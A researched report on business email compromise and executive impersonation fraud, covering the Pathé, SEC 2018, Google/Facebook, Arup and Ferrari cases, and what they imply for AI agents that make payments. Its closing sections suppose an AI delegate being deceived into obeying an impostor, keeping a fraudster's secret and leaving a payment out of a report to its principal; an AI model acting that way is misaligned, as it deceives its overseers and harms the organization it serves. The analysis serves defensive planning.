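# Business email compromise and executive impersonation fraud as precedents for deceiving AI delegates

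## How executive and supplier impersonation works, and why AI delegates face it

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated business identity to get a payment or data. Typically, a finance employee receives an email that seems to come from the chief executive or a regular supplier and sends money to an account the criminal controls. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has figures on BEC from October 2013 onward. Criminals no longer rely only on email, and the definition in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, also covers compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

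Some organizations and individuals now let software handle payments and requests of this kind. An AI delegate is an AI agent with authority to pay, buy, negotiate or disclose information for a principal, the person or organization it acts for. It deals with counterparties, the other parties to a transaction or conversation, whose interests differ from the principal's. A delegate that pays invoices reads much the same inbox as an accounts clerk, and a criminal can send it the same fraudulent messages.

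### The main forms

Most of the recurring forms of this fraud already appear in the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise*, a public notice with figures up to May 2016. In executive impersonation, the criminal poses as a senior officer of the victim's organization and writes from a hacked or imitated account to the employee who normally processes transfers, or sometimes directly to the company's bank. In a variant, he poses as a lawyer with a confidential or urgent matter, often at the end of the working day or week, when banks abroad are about to close.

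Supplier impersonation means posing as a supplier to redirect payment of a real invoice or send a fake one. The same method works by impersonating any outside firm that handles a victim's money. In January 2023 a workers' union in Dorchester, Massachusetts, lost $6.4 million after an email that appeared to come from its investment manager changed the receiving bank account, according to the complaint summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover Over $5M*. The Guardian Nigeria reported that the sender's address differed from the real one by one letter.

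Fraud from a hacked mailbox is harder to spot, because the criminal can read real correspondence and may write from the real address. The FBI describes criminals who took over an employee's account and sent invoices to the business contacts they found in it. The employer might learn of the fraud only when one of those contacts asked about a payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* describes a gang that stole more than $38 million, starting in August 2022 or earlier. Its members broke into email accounts, mainly to follow genuine transactions, and then posed as the trusted business partner to redirect the money.

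Some criminals ask for records instead of payments. Shortly before the 2016 tax season, criminals posing as executives began asking human resources and bookkeeping staff for W-2 forms (the US annual statements of wages and tax) or for lists of employees' personal information. The FBI found that some victims who had recognized and avoided the payment fraud still fell for this one. Criminals sell the data or use it to file false tax returns, according to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*.

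### One fraud from start to finish

The FBI wrote that criminals study a company before trying to defraud it and can identify the people and procedures needed for a wire transfer, though how they choose their victims is largely unknown. Some first send phishing emails to collect names and travel dates. Fraudulent requests have coincided with trips by the impersonated executive, and the amounts tend to resemble the victim's ordinary payments.

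The next stage of the fraud is unusually well documented for Pathé Netherlands, the Dutch arm of a French cinema company, because its finance director went to court over his dismissal. This account comes mostly from *Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed* (von Sychowski, 2018), which draws on the Amsterdam court's ruling.

On March 8, 2018, Dertje Meijer, the managing director of Pathé NL, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive of the French parent company, asking whether the accounting firm KPMG had been in touch. In a second email, the impostor wrote that the group was buying a company in Dubai, that the deal was strictly confidential, and that she should reply only to the chief executive's "personal" email address. From then on her questions went to the criminals. The impostor justified the secrecy as an advantage over competitors and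 wrote that he alone would inform the people affected, according to DutchNews' *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018).

He then asked for €826,521. Meijer wondered whether this could go ahead without the supervisory board, and he told her he would take care of it. She forwarded the exchange to the finance director, Edwin Slutter, and said it was strange. A document arrived the next day with the names and signatures of the French chief executive and the family shareholders.

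The criminals told the company to send the money to an account in the name of Towering Stars General Trading, which had no obvious connection with Pathé or KPMG. DutchNews places the account in Dubai, while von Sychowski mentions a KPMG employee in Canada as the recipient. When the criminals requested a second payment, of €2,479,563, Meijer asked to discuss it by telephone. They refused by email, saying a call would breach KPMG's standards. Slutter commented that he had never experienced anything like it. The company made that payment and two more, drawing on the French group's shared cash pool once its own money ran short. By March 27 it had sent €19,244,304. The fraud came out when head office in Paris asked what the withdrawals were for.

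Two senior people noticed something odd and asked sensible questions about it, but they asked the person who was deceiving them. The court found no evidence that anyone at Pathé had taken part in or known about the fraud.

The last step is moving the money before anyone can recall it. In the Massachusetts case, the union's $6.4 million passed through a series of accounts, some in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Nigeria, according to The Sun Nigeria's *US cracks down on Nigeria-linked email scam, recovers millions*. Members of the $38 million gang had set up shell companies and opened accounts under fictitious identities to receive the proceeds. Other criminals use money mules, people who receive the funds in their own accounts and pass them on. According to the FBI, some mules are themselves victims of romance or employment scams and do not know the money is stolen.

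A quick report can still save part of the money. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 incidents of all kinds, including BEC, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake.

### Reported losses

Victims filed 24,768 BEC complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of $3.05 billion, second only to investment fraud. BEC losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024, so they are growing more slowly than losses from internet crime as a whole, which rose 26 percent in a year. But individual BEC losses are unusually large, averaging about $123,000 per complaint, compared with $20,699 across all complaints.

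These totals include only losses reported to the FBI, and an unknown number of victims never report theirs, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Companies are reluctant to reveal that they were fooled by someone posing as an executive. An older count gives some idea of the gap. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) puts worldwide "exposed" losses from October 2013 to December 2023 at $55.5 billion, based on victims' complaints, information from law enforcement and filings by financial institutions. The complaints alone account for about $21.7 billion, less than two fifths. The notice does not define "exposed", and the word may include money that criminals tried to steal but did not get, so neither figure should be compared with the annual losses. Loss figures also miss stolen records, such as payroll files, because they have no obvious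 price when they are taken.

The 2025 report also counts AI-related complaints for the first time, linking AI to 135 BEC complaints and $30.3 million of losses, about 1 percent of the BEC total. The FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, so the figures reflect what victims noticed or suspected. Readers can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or a program wrote it. The FBI said the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some complainants may also blame AI wrongly, but with so few complaints carrying the label, undercounting looks like the bigger error.

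### The campaign of August 2026

Between August 3 and 5, 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails from one campaign targeting accounts payable departments, nearly nine in ten of them addressed to users in the United States. In each email, the sender posed as a senior executive of the recipient's company, usually the chief executive, approved an invoice, and asked for nearly $50,000 to be sent through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for transfers between bank accounts.

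The criminals had registered two domains on July 31, one of them imitating the domain of ServiceNow, a business software company. Below the executive's signature, they placed a detailed ServiceNow invoice to the recipient's company for an annual subscription. Below that was a short "forwarded" conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The email thus combined executive and supplier impersonation, and a clerk who doubted the invoice could mistake the conversation for confirmation that it was real.

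The emails had flaws, including a display name that did not match the sending address, forwarded messages without the header data that real ones carry, and some subject lines with the misspelling "ACH Parment". Microsoft also found signs of generative AI in the email template, such as long explanatory comments in its code, but cautioned that these signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced. Microsoft does not report how many recipients paid.

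Business email compromise (BEC) once took weeks of attention to a single target, but criminals now also carry it out in bulk. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that an automated BEC campaign earlier in 2026 reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. Criminals working at that volume do not need to know whether a person or an AI delegate opens each email.

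### The clerk and the delegate

Anyone asked to pay money or disclose information needs to check both that the sender is who he claims to be and that this person has the authority to order it. Confirming one does not confirm the other. Even if the emails to Meijer had really come from the French chief executive, she would still have needed to know whether he could bypass the supervisory board. Similarly, a supplier may announce its own new bank account but cannot approve its own invoice. A message from a colleague's genuine address is weak evidence of who sent it if a criminal has the password.

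In executive impersonation, a stranger poses to an AI delegate as its principal, or as someone who can give orders in the principal's name. In supplier impersonation, the stranger poses as a known counterparty. Neither requires prompt injection, which is placing text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A false invoice can differ from a real one only in its account number, so a delegate may understand its task perfectly and still carry it out for the wrong person.

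Like the clerk, an AI delegate handles someone else's money under instructions it did not write. Both have to keep ordinary business moving, and neither would be useful if it refused every unusual request.

Some differences between clerks and AI delegates help the criminal, and others hinder him. Speed mostly helps him. The Pathé fraud ran for nineteen days, which left time for second thoughts between payments, whereas a delegate with access to a bank account could make four payments in a minute. A thousand companies may also run delegates on the same model, while their clerks would differ in temperament and experience, so a criminal who finds wording that works on one delegate can try it on the rest. He may be able to rehearse on his own copy first.

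A clerk can also ask a colleague, who may know that the chief executive is on holiday or that the supplier never changes banks. A delegate has only the records and contacts that its principal has connected to it. It identifies people mainly through text, such as a name, an address and a writing style, all of which a criminal can imitate. If its software passes on only the body of an email, the delegate won't receive a mismatched sending address like the one that exposed the August campaign. If it receives the full header, it can check every address letter by letter, which tired or hurried clerks are unlikely to do.

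The FBI describes criminals who impersonate executives to pressure staff into acting quickly or secretly. This works partly because employees fear losing their jobs. An AI delegate has no job to lose, but it may still comply, because developers train AI models to be helpful and follow instructions, and the order appears to come from the principal it exists to serve. Testing would have to establish whether lacking this fear makes a delegate safer than a clerk.

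Organizations have long relied on a few controls that don't require anyone to judge whether a message sounds right, though some carry over to software better than others. Callback verification confirms a request through contact details already on file, never those supplied in the request. The FBI was recommending this for telephone checks a decade ago. Dual approval requires two separate approvers to consent to a payment. A payment limit caps the amount one actor can send, per transaction or over a period. In a payee-name check, the bank compares the name the payer gives with the name on the receiving account.

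## Companies with payment controls that still paid: the SEC's 2018 investigation

Nine companies listed on US stock exchanges had written rules for approving payments and still sent a total of nearly $100 million to criminals posing as their executives or suppliers. They recovered almost none of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, investigated whether their controls met legal requirements and published its findings on October 16, 2018.

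It did so under Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets the SEC publish a report on an investigation without bringing a case. The SEC had issued only 16 such reports since 1996, according to *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018), a client note from the law firm Covington. The SEC did not name the nine companies, which had substantial revenues and worked in technology, machinery, real estate, energy, finance and consumer goods.

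### The losses and how they came to light

Each company lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million. First Reference, a compliance publisher, quoted the SEC's two most detailed accounts of the frauds. In one, a company made 14 wire payments over several weeks at the request of someone impersonating an executive and lost more than $45 million. It stopped paying only when a foreign bank raised an alert. In the other, a company accepted new bank details from someone posing as a supplier and paid eight invoices, worth $1.5 million, over several months. It learned of the fraud when the real supplier complained that its invoices were overdue.

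The two largest losses make up at least three quarters of the total, so the typical victim among the nine lost a few million dollars.

Outsiders exposed both frauds, and the SEC found other companies that had learned of theirs from a bank or the police. When a criminal impersonates a supplier, the real supplier is still waiting for its money and will eventually ask for it, so the fraud can last roughly until then. If a fake executive invents an acquisition, nobody is expecting the payment, so nobody complains that it is missing.

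Audit Analytics, a research firm that tracks company filings, could not identify the nine companies, so it looked for similar frauds that companies had disclosed. The closest parallel to the largest loss is the fraud at Ubiquiti Networks, which makes networking equipment. Its Hong Kong subsidiary made 14 transfers totaling $46.7 million after a first fraudulent email on May 19, 2015. The chief accounting officer made the transfers in response to emails that seemed to come from the chief executive and a lawyer at the law firm Latham & Watkins. The company discovered the fraud on June 5, after the FBI contacted it. The number of payments and the amount fit the SEC's anonymous case, but that is not enough to show that the two cases are the same.

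Ubiquiti blamed its finance department for not keeping up with the company's growth. Audit Analytics found nine disclosed frauds. Six of the companies had reported theirs in SEC filings, and only three of those six acknowledged a "material weakness", meaning a serious gap in financial controls.

### How the approval rules failed

According to *SEC Issues Report on Cybersecurity Internal Controls* (2018), a summary by another law firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth, the nine companies required sign-off at a set level for payment requests, managers had to approve outgoing wires, and staff had to verify changes to a supplier's details. Fraudsters posing as executives got past these rules with fairly crude emails that often contained spelling mistakes. They usually wrote to mid-level finance employees who rarely dealt with the executive being impersonated and had no part in the kind of deal described.

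Each false executive referred the employee to a supposed outside lawyer, who gave the payment instructions. The criminals used the names of real lawyers and law firms, but with email addresses at domains such as "consultant.com", according to Journal of Accountancy's *After investigation, SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018). In one email, they claimed that the deal was "in coordination with and under the supervision of the SEC". Involving a lawyer made it look as if a second person had confirmed the story, much as the forwarded conversation did in the August 2026 campaign.

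One company required two people to authorize every wire. The accounting employee who received the false emails told unqualified subordinates to approve the payments. The payments may have had the required number of approvals, but only one person had decided to make them. Dual approval protects a company only if the second approver is free to refuse and has a source of information other than the first approver, and a subordinate who signs because the boss asked meets neither condition.

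At another company, an employee misread the authorization policy and believed he could approve payments at a level reserved for the chief financial officer. The SEC treated this as a failure to understand the policy. But the money left the company, so the payment process evidently did not check whether someone of his rank could approve that amount. The limit depended on employees reading the policy correctly.

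More broadly, employees at all nine companies misread the existing rules to mean that an email was enough to send a large wire or change a supplier's bank details. An employee can make this mistake while trying to obey. If a rule requires the chief executive's approval, an email in the chief executive's name looks like that approval. The rule specified who had to approve, but the employees relied on the email itself as proof of who had sent it.

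Many recipients asked no questions, even when the transaction had nothing to do with their job and the requests kept coming. Seniority did not help much, since two of the people who started payments for false executives were chief accounting officers. At Pathé, the managing director did ask questions, but she sent them to the impostor. Telling staff to ask when in doubt therefore does little good unless the company also names someone they can reach without using the suspicious message.

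### How the supplier records changed

Supplier impersonation took more technical skill. The criminals broke into the email accounts of the companies' foreign suppliers and used them to write to the companies' purchasing staff. They got the staff to share information about real purchase orders and invoices, then asked them to change the supplier's bank details and attached altered invoices showing the new account.

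The purchasing employee passed the request to the accounting staff who kept the supplier records. They changed the account, and the company's next payments on its outstanding invoices went to the criminals.

The accounting staff received the request from a colleague in purchasing whom they had good reason to trust, but who had only forwarded it. Each department could reasonably assume that the other had checked the request, since accounting kept the records and purchasing knew the supplier. Replying to the supplier's usual email address would not have helped, because the criminal was reading that mailbox, but callback verification could have stopped the change.

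### Bad rules or disobeyed rules

Law firms that summarized the report disagree slightly about where the fault lay. Hunton Andrews Kurth stressed that some companies' written controls may have been adequate but employees did not follow them. Perkins Coie (2018) put weak authorization procedures and weak checks on supplier changes first among the causes, ahead of employees' mistakes. The companies' response supports Perkins Coie. All nine improved their training afterwards, but they also tightened their procedures for authorizing payments and changing supplier details, which they would hardly have needed to do if the old ones had been sound. Rules that staff at nine companies could read as permission to pay because of an email were poorly written, even if a careful reader would have understood them differently.

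The employees' share of the blame may also be overstated because the companies were under investigation for inadequate controls, and an employee who had misread a good policy was a more convenient explanation for them than a missing policy. (At least one employer elsewhere has sued the employee who was deceived.) However, the SEC did not rely only on the companies' accounts, since its staff also read the emails between employees and criminals.

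The SEC also chose these companies because they had paid the fraudsters. Its report shows several ways in which dual approval or a check on supplier changes can fail, but not how often they fail, because it does not count the frauds that the same rules stopped at these companies or at others.

### Why the SEC brought no charges

The law in question, Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the same 1934 act, requires listed companies to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization" and that nobody gets access to the company's assets without it. A payment ordered by someone impersonating the chief executive fails this test because management never authorized it.

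But the law requires only reasonable assurance. Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues quote the statutory definition in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*: the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A prudent official can be deceived, and the SEC stated that a company does not break the law merely by falling victim to such a fraud.

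The SEC gave only a brief explanation for not bringing charges. It cited the facts of the incidents and what the companies did after discovering them, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018). Besides the changes to approvals and supplier records, the companies had improved how they reconciled accounts and sent notices of outgoing payments, both of which help reveal a fraud already under way.

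Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues (2018), in *Stop Payment*, considered the SEC's decision lenient. The threat was widespread and had been well known for years, they wrote, and cheap, readily available controls could have stopped it. They concluded that the SEC would not second-guess companies that design their controls in good faith, but was prepared to bring such cases in future. Perkins Coie also warned companies not to count on the same treatment. The SEC had followed an earlier Section 21(a) report, on digital tokens, with enforcement action against companies that sold unregistered tokens.

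The SEC left the choice of controls to the companies, which it considered best placed to know their own operations. But companies must fit their controls to current risks, revise them as those risks change, and train the people who apply them. These duties are separate from the duty to publish accurate accounts, which a company can meet even if its payment controls are useless. As First Reference pointed out, a company that correctly records stolen money as an expense has not misstated its finances.

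### The fraud on Google and Facebook

A fraud that exploited real purchases took more from Google and Facebook combined than the SEC's nine companies lost in total. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus, according to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The Latvian broadcaster LSM traced the company, Quanta Computer Inc. SIA, to an apartment building in Daugavpils. The similarly named Quanta Computer is a large manufacturer in Taiwan.

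Google and Facebook regularly did business worth millions of dollars with the real manufacturer. Between 2013 and 2015, their employees and agents received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff, telling them to pay what they owed the manufacturer into the Latvian company's accounts, and they sent more than $120 million. US prosecutors did not name the two victims, but a Lithuanian court document did, according to *Lithuanian man brought to US to face $100 million fraud case* (2017). A person familiar with the case put the losses at about $23 million for Google in 2013 and $98 million for Facebook in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man involved in scheme that bilked Facebook and Google* (2019).

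Rimasauskas quickly moved the money on to accounts in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong. Lithuanian police arrested him in March 2017, and he pleaded guilty in New York two years later to one count of wire fraud. In December 2019, the judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

Both companies fared much better than the SEC's nine. Google said it had recovered its money, and Facebook said it had recovered most of its own. If the restitution order reflects what was still missing, the two had recovered nearly four fifths of the total. In *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York credited the companies and their banks with acting quickly. Recovery on this scale is unusual. Downes and colleagues explain that criminals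 often send the money to countries unlikely to help US investigators. The SEC's nine companies could not get their money back even though they knew which foreign accounts had received it.

### Why the paperwork matched

Before paying an invoice, accounts departments commonly compare it with the purchase order and delivery record. This catches invoices for goods that nobody ordered or received. It would not have caught Rimasauskas, because the emails concerned money that Google and Facebook owed for real goods. These records can show that a company owes a supplier money, but not which bank account belongs to that supplier. To check the account, the companies needed a source the criminal had not supplied, such as bank details already on file or a call to a known contact at the manufacturer.

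Rimasauskas also used forged documents, though prosecutors describe him using them to deceive banks, not the staff of Google and Facebook. He had false invoices, contracts and letters submitted to the banks to explain the large sums they were handling. The documents carried false corporate stamps and what appeared to be the signatures of the victims' executives.

A bank employee might have wondered why a company registered at an apartment building was handling such large sums. The employee could have found an explanation in the contract, and the amounts and invoices would have matched it. But all of these documents came from the man whose conduct they were supposed to explain, so their agreement showed only that he had been consistent. If the bank had asked him for more documents, he could have forged those too, but asking Google or Facebook directly could have exposed him.

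The Latvian company's name would also have weakened a payee-name check, because it was nearly identical to the real supplier's. Such a check works well against a criminal who collects money in the name of a stranger or an unrelated shell company, like the one in the Pathé fraud, but poorly against one who has registered the supplier's name in another country.

### What a rule-following delegate would have changed

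An AI delegate that applied its principal's written rules exactly would have avoided several of these losses. Given a list of qualified approvers, it would have rejected a sign-off from anyone else, however firmly a manager asked. It would have noticed that a supposed lawyer at a well-known firm was writing from "consultant.com". The mid-level employees went along with deals far outside their work, but a delegate whose job was to pay routine invoices could have declined to fund a foreign acquisition. It also would not have grown tired or used to the routine by the fourteenth payment.

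Much of this depends on how the principal expresses the rule. The employee who thought he had the chief financial officer's authority was interpreting a policy written in ordinary language. A delegate that receives the same policy as text must also interpret it, and can get it wrong. Neither the employee nor the delegate could exceed a limit that the bank or the payment software enforces.

Following the rules exactly would not have prevented the misreading that occurred at all nine companies. If a rule requires the chief executive's approval but doesn't specify how that approval must arrive, a delegate can obey it and still pay because of an email. A clerk might find the request odd and hesitate, though the SEC's cases suggest that many clerks do not. The false supplier would probably have deceived a delegate too. His message came from the supplier's real mailbox, a real colleague forwarded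 it, and the attached invoice matched a real order. A delegate would have noticed the new account number, but so did the staff who typed it into the records. The staff had no rule requiring them to confirm it through a contact the criminal did not control, and a delegate without that rule would have been no better off.

In the Google and Facebook fraud, an AI delegate that compared sender addresses letter by letter might have spotted the false email accounts. If instructed to compare a supplier's country with its bank's, it might also have questioned why a Taiwanese manufacturer wanted to be paid in Latvia or Cyprus. If neither check had caught the fraud, the delegate would have paid, because the debt was genuine and the company name was right.

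An AI delegate could also delay discovery of the fraud. The company that paid eight false invoices found out because the real supplier complained and someone took the complaint seriously. A delegate that answered suppliers' emails might look up the invoices, find them marked as paid, and tell the supplier that they had been paid.

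## Cloned voices and a false lawyer: the scheme charged in New York in 2026

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a fraud much like some the SEC had investigated eight years earlier. A false chief executive brought an employee into a secret deal, and a false lawyer told the employee where to send the money. This time the employee could also hear the chief executive's voice and sometimes see his face. Prosecutors put the losses at about $129 million.

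Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit each face seven counts, including wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested them between June and September 2026, and the United States has asked for their extradition. The charges are unproved, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny them, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026). Nearly everything public about the scheme comes from the prosecutors.

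### From an email to a wire transfer

Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies worldwide, often through their accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The employees it approached typically had the authority to approve a large wire transfer.

Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes one of the opening emails, which is reproduced in the indictment. An employee at a major New York investment bank received it on October 8, 2024. The supposed chief executive wrote, "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." The email came through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and named an outside lawyer for the employee to call to arrange a "compliance call" later that day.

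The signature service may have helped the email look genuine. Such a service normally sends every customer's documents from the service's own address. If the criminals had opened an ordinary account, an employee who checked the sender's address would have found the real address of a well-known company.

The group would then try to get the employee on a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive. The fake chief executive would refer the employee to another member of the group, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and would eventually give the account details. The money went to accounts in nine countries, including Spain, Singapore and China, and the group converted it into cryptocurrency.

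Prosecutors listed six victims. The smallest loss was $2.7 million, at a bank in Rhode Island, and the largest was $11.6 million, at a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The others were two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food maker. Together the six lost about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the unlisted victims lost similar amounts, about two dozen companies paid, around 1 percent or less of those targeted. If prosecutors listed the largest losses, more companies paid. The scheme could evidently make money even if almost every target ignored or refused it.

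It is hard to tell how much the cloned voices contributed. In their press release, prosecutors did not identify the software or explain how the imitation worked, and the Pathé fraud succeeded by email alone. But criminals who can imitate the chief executive's voice can offer to speak by telephone, which the Pathé impostors had to refuse because it could have given them away.

### What the false lawyer added

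According to the indictment, the group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked up the name would probably have found a real person with a suitable job, but could not have confirmed from the search that this was the man on the phone.

The employee also had to contact the lawyer, which made the conversation feel like the employee's own check. It looked like callback verification, but the employee had learned whom to call from the email that needed checking. A call to the law firm's main number, taken from its website or an old invoice, could have reached the real lawyer.

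Confirmation is useful only if the person giving it might have said no. The false lawyer's confirmation was worthless as evidence because the employee would have heard the same answer whether or not the chief executive was real. A real chief executive's lawyer would have confirmed the deal, and the false lawyer belonged to the same group as the false chief executive.

People easily miss this because the two callers had different voices, jobs and employers, and played different parts. The chief executive supplied the authority to order a payment, and the lawyer explained its strange features, such as the unfamiliar account and the secrecy. An employee might hesitate to question the chief executive about such details but would expect a lawyer to handle them.

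A false lawyer can also deceive senior people. In September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* that a scam had cost the bank nearly €100 million and that a bank chairman had believed he was talking to a lawyer.

### How secrecy prevented checks

Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In one passage, the lawyer says confidentiality matters more than usual because the company being acquired is publicly listed, and he mentions insider trading. In case the employee wonders whether any colleagues have signed the nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer then says that "XYZ", meaning the chief executive, "said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd", and gives the answer "not yet".

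This answer makes it seem that the lawyer has spoken to the chief executive recently, so each impostor vouches for the other. The employee also gathers that discussing the deal with any colleague would be improper. And because the chief executive had supposedly predicted the question, an employee who keeps asking seems to be failing a small test of discretion. Brinsa observes that even talking quietly to the person at the next desk would now feel like going around the boss.

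The pretext works because companies do keep acquisitions secret, and talking about one can be illegal. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises readers to treat urgency and secrecy as warning signs, and to ask whether their organization normally works this way. This is sound advice where confidential deals are rare, but it is less useful at an investment bank, where they are routine.

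A company can point out to employees that a request for secrecy is no reason to avoid people who already know the secret, though telling them to ignore such requests won't solve the problem. If the story were true, the chief executive and the real lawyer would already know about the deal, so an employee could call either of them on their usual number without breaching confidentiality. An honest executive might still dislike the interruption.

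This kind of call would have exposed the group's story as false, so the criminals had to stop the employee from thinking of it. They did so partly by keeping the employee busy with calls, a document to sign and a lawyer who seemed ready to help.

### The wire that the back office stopped

The employee at the New York investment bank was convinced and authorized a wire of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office, which processes payments, stopped the wire, at the last moment according to Edelson (2026) in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*.

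About a month later, prosecutors say, the bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same routine. The amounts are nearly the same and both victims were financial firms, so neither payment size nor inexperience with money transfers explains the different outcomes well. According to Brinsa, the outcomes differed because the fraud worked on the intended target at both banks but did not get past the people behind the target in New York.

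This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The indictment mentions the back office in half a sentence and gives no reason for its decision. Staff may have noticed an unfamiliar payee, called someone, or found a form missing. Prosecutors also haven't described what happened inside the Rhode Island bank. It may have had no second check, or its staff may have carried one out and found nothing wrong. The comparison shows that a company can still stop a payment after a deceived employee has authorized it, but not which kind of check is most likely to do so.

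Whatever prompted the back office to hold the wire, its staff probably benefited from not having been targeted themselves. Nothing in the published account suggests that the criminals spoke to anyone at the bank except the employee. Staff who had not heard the chief executive's voice or signed the nondisclosure agreement could judge the $2.85 million payment by its amount and destination. Unlike the subordinates who approved payments in one of the SEC's cases, they could apparently hold a wire without first contradicting the boss.

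### A video call at Arup and a question at Ferrari

In two incidents from 2024, fraudsters used the same methods with opposite results. At Arup, a British engineering company, an employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. He suspected phishing, but his doubts faded when he joined a video call with people he recognized as the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. He discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office.

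Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The criminals had apparently prepared the video in advance from public footage. Police said the criminals had the employee introduce himself but did not really converse with him, and ended the meeting abruptly after giving instructions. They sent further instructions by message and in individual calls.

An employee who doubts one person's identity may reasonably feel reassured when several colleagues treat that person as genuine, because in an ordinary meeting any of them might object to an impostor. At Arup, the additional people made the call more convincing, but they were impostors too, so none of them would have objected. The employee was relying on a rule of thumb that had worked until recently because it had been difficult to fill a meeting with impostors who looked like particular colleagues.

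The attempt on Ferrari in July 2024 began much like the scheme charged in New York. Someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, sent an executive WhatsApp messages about a large acquisition from an unfamiliar number. The sender promised a nondisclosure agreement from a lawyer and claimed that Italy's market regulator already knew about the deal. A call followed, in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. According to Bloomberg's report of the incident, the executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone in the voice. He said he needed to verify the caller's identity, and the caller hung up when asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to the executive a few days before.

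Meijer's questions at Pathé were about the deal, so the impostor could invent answers. The Ferrari executive asked for a fact that the real Vigna would know and an impostor probably would not, so speaking fluently did not help the caller. The executive was also senior and knew Vigna personally, whereas most of the mid-level employees in the SEC's cases would have had no private conversation to ask about.

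A personal question like this would fail if Vigna had recommended the book in an email and the criminal had access to his mailbox. A real executive may also fail the test because he has forgotten what he said last week. The Ferrari executive asked only because he was already suspicious. At Arup, a personal question might have exposed the prepared video, but the call had removed the suspicion that would have prompted one. A routine callback is a better basis for a company rule because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

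### How the same pressures would affect a delegate

These criminals all deceived humans, so any implications for AI delegates are inferences. Secrecy, rank and apparent confirmation would each affect a delegate differently.

An AI delegate would not feel disloyal for checking with someone, but it could mistake an order to keep an acquisition secret for a proper instruction, because principals often want their delegates to keep business information confidential. If the delegate accepted a false nondisclosure agreement, the agreement would stay in its records, and the delegate might later leave the payment out of a report to the finance director because the agreement appeared to require this. A conscientious delegate could keep the criminal's secret more reliably than a clerk, who might complain to a colleague.

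The principal can limit this danger by having the payment software, not the delegate, notify a named person of every large transfer. The notice then goes out even if a criminal persuades the delegate to stay silent. The principal can also tell the delegate that it may always contact the principal through an address already on file, even when someone asks for secrecy.

Rank matters to a delegate mainly because it determines whose orders the delegate follows, so a stranger who passes for the chief executive can direct it. The safest remedy is to tie authority to a login or another protected channel, not to a name in an email or a voice on the telephone. This will sometimes annoy the real chief executive, for instance when he calls from an airport and can't get a payment made. An employee might make an exception to avoid offending him, but a delegate has less reason to, provided the company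 has told it that the rule applies to him too.

A cloned voice may have little effect on a delegate that receives calls only as written transcripts. The delegate would not recognize the boss's accent, but it would also miss the mechanical tone that the Ferrari executive heard. A criminal with the right words might not need to clone the voice.

Apparent confirmation by several people could be the most dangerous of the three, because a delegate can collect it quickly. Given the New York email, a delegate might search for the lawyer, find his profile at a real firm, call the number in the email and record that he had confirmed the deal. Its file would look complete, but everything in it except the profile would have come from the criminals.

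Software could be good at noticing this if designed to. Busy people seldom record where they got each telephone number and address, but a delegate that does can trace the lawyer's number back to the original email and decline to count his answer as a second source.

A delegate could also ask a question like the one at Ferrari, but most of what it knows about its principal is in emails, calendars and files, and a criminal who has broken into the mailbox may know the same things. A fact from a conversation outside those records would be safer, but the delegate probably wouldn't know it either.

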